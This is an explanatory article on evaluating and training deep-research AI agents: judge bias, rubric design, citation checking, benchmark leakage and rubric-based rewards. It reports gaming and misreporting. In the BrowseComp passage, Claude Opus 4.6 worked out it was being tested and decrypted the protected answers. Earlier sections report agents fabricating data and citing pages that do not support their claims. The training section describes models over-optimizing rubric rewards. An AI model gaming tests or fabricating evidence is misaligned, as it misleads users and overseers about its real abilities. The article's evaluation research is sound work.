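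Random mistakes by a judge mostly shrink the differences between agents, but mistakes that favour one agent can reverse their ranking. Suppose agent A covers 50% of the criteria and agent B covers 47%. The judge recognizes everything they cover but also wrongly accepts 5% of the criteria A missed and 15% of those B missed, perhaps because B writes in a style similar to the judge's. A then scores 52.5% and B 55.0%. On DRBench Pro, seven of the 16 agents scored between 44.8% and 47.9%, so a slightly different judge could easily change their order.

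Asthana and colleagues used human experts because earlier research had found that model judges favour longer answers and their own output. Coverage rubrics also favour longer reports. If a rubric has no penalties, adding a page can raise the score but never lower it. Evaluators can limit this bias by setting a maximum length or comparing reports of similar length.

Scores also depend on which model writes the criteria. Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten DRBench Pro cases with Kimi K2.6 in place of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5's average fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Claude Opus 5 still came first, so its lead doesn't depend entirely on criteria written by a related model. But the other agents' scores also fell by 12 to 18 points, so the 57% result reflects how the rubric was built as much as what agents can do.

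A rubric can also omit something important because its author didn't know about it. If the council's agent finds a new study that contradicts all the earlier ones, a rubric based on the earlier studies gives it no credit. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that models that write criteria without research tend to focus on clarity and relevance and miss the facts that matter for the task. They have an agent research the subject first, looking for common mistakes as well as facts, and then write the criteria.

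### Citations that do not support the claim

A link makes a claim look reliable even if the page doesn't support it. In one consulting task, Claude wrote about reassigning delivery riders in India and cited a Chinese electronics datasheet and two programming questions on Stack Overflow. All three pages exist, so software that only checks for broken links would have accepted them.

Asthana and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to sort the experts' comments by type of failure. It found false citations in 23 of the 210 reports, or 11%, and fabricated data in 81, or 39%. The agents had different weaknesses:

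| Agent | Reports with false citations | Reports with fabricated data |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 70 | 17 of 70 |
| Claude | 7 of 70 | 48 of 70 |
| Gemini | 5 of 70 | 16 of 70 |

These are shares of reports, not citations, so they don't measure how likely any one link is to be wrong. They are also rough, since a second classifier, based on keywords, agreed poorly with the model about which failures the comments described. The experts may also have missed some false citations, though the second reviewer was supposed to check that each source existed and supported its claim.

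A citation that passes this check may still point to an unreliable page, and a report with accurate citations can mislead by leaving out contrary evidence. Some errors begin earlier in the run, as when an agent writes an invented figure into its notes and later treats it as a finding. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) therefore introduces a benchmark that checks the whole trajectory for such errors, not only the final report.

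### A changing web and leaked answers

Two runs of the same agent on the live web may find different pages because a site has changed or a search engine has reordered its results. A later run may score higher because somebody has since published a good summary of the subject. Several benchmarks avoid this by providing a fixed collection of pages, such as DRBench Pro's copy of Wikipedia from July 2026. However, doing well on a fixed collection does not show that an agent can find recent information or cope with unreliable pages. Mind2Web 2 instead uses the live web, with 130 everyday tasks whose answers change over time and another agent as the judge.

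An agent searching the live web can also find the benchmark's answers, which appear in academic papers, blog posts and GitHub discussions, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026). In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the protected answers.

After improving its detection of such cases, Anthropic corrected the published scores. For teams of Opus 4.6 agents, it found 11 more questions that the agents had solved in an unintended way. When it reran these questions with the leaked pages blocked, the agents still got eight right. The model's system card reports that the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the weaker Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports that 5 of 11 answers remained correct and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. The leaks that Anthropic found therefore had little effect on the scores,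 but answers that relied on any leaks it missed are still counted.

Blocking known pages works only until new ones appear, and agents can create new ones. Some commercial websites automatically turn each search query into a permanent public page. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* points out that an agent's queries can then leave traces of its reasoning for agents that take the test later. New questions would help more than a longer list of blocked pages, and LiveDRBench's design makes them easy to add.

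### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers can also use rubric scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. This lets them train agents on questions that have no single right answer, but the quality of the criteria limits how well the training works.

DR Tulu, an open 8-billion-weight research model, updates its criteria during training, based on the model's own attempts and on search results. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, instead prepare the criteria in advance. A model starts from a broad topic, divides it into smaller questions and finds documents that answer each one. It then writes the criteria and the research question together from this material, so the rubric doesn't require anything that the question leaves out. The reward for a report is

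$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}},$$

where the last three terms reward the right format, good citations and sufficient searching. Suppose two reports get full marks for format and searching. One meets 80% of the rubric but has no sound citations, so it scores 0.7. The other meets only 60% but has perfect citations, and it scores 0.8. DeepRubric matched or beat DR Tulu with 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, roughly a thirteenth as many.

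Both methods reward only the final report, so if the agent finds an excellent study and then summarizes it badly, training discourages the search that found it. Dr.Credit adds a separate reward for each search and page visit. For every criterion, a judge keeps a list of the evidence that the agent has already found. When the agent opens a page, the judge scores the new support it provides, so a page that repeats known facts earns nothing. A search earns credit for the useful pages it led to, and a little for useful snippets. Training then uses

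$$\tilde A_t = A^{O} + A_t^{rg},$$

where $A^{O}$ compares the final report with others on the same question and $A_t^{rg}$ compares step $t$ with other research steps. If the report has an advantage of −0.6 but the search has one of 1.5, the total for the search is 0.9, and training reinforces it. The final writing step still gets −0.6.

Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, Dr.Credit averaged 61.7 across four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for training on final reports alone. On questions held out from its training collection, it scored 70.6, close to the 71.5 of Kimi K3, a far larger model with the same tools. It was much further behind on the expert criteria of ResearchRubrics, with 50.3 to Kimi K3's 58.0, so some of what it learned may be specific to the kind of rubric it trained on. But it beat Kimi K3 on ResearchQA, 79.8 to 76.7, so the training helped on other questions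 too.

Live searches make this kind of training slow and expensive. *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) replaced them with searches of a local collection, which cut the waiting time per run from 186 seconds to 0.8. The resulting agents did as well on the live web as agents trained there.

A model can also write the rubrics for its own training. When Mei and colleagues tried this, the first round improved reasoning but made the model worse at research tasks. Two further rounds restored much of the balance between the two. Developers who tested only reasoning after the first round would have missed the decline in research performance.

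Training on a rubric also makes similar rubrics less useful for evaluation. The model may learn to give each expected topic a brief mention, or to write in a way that the judge tends to accept, which raises its score even if its reports are no more useful. Other imperfect verifiers have the same over-optimization problem, which Shan and Shao describe as overfitting to one flawed version of the criteria. A developer can reduce it by generating several rubrics for each question and averaging the rewards, so the model gains less from exploiting the wording of any one rubric. Updating the rubrics as the model changes can also help, but Shan and Shao warn that the rubrics and the model may then drift together away from what people wanted.

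Using a different judge for the evaluation helps, but experts would provide better evidence by comparing reports from before and after training without knowing which is which, and checking some of the citations themselves.
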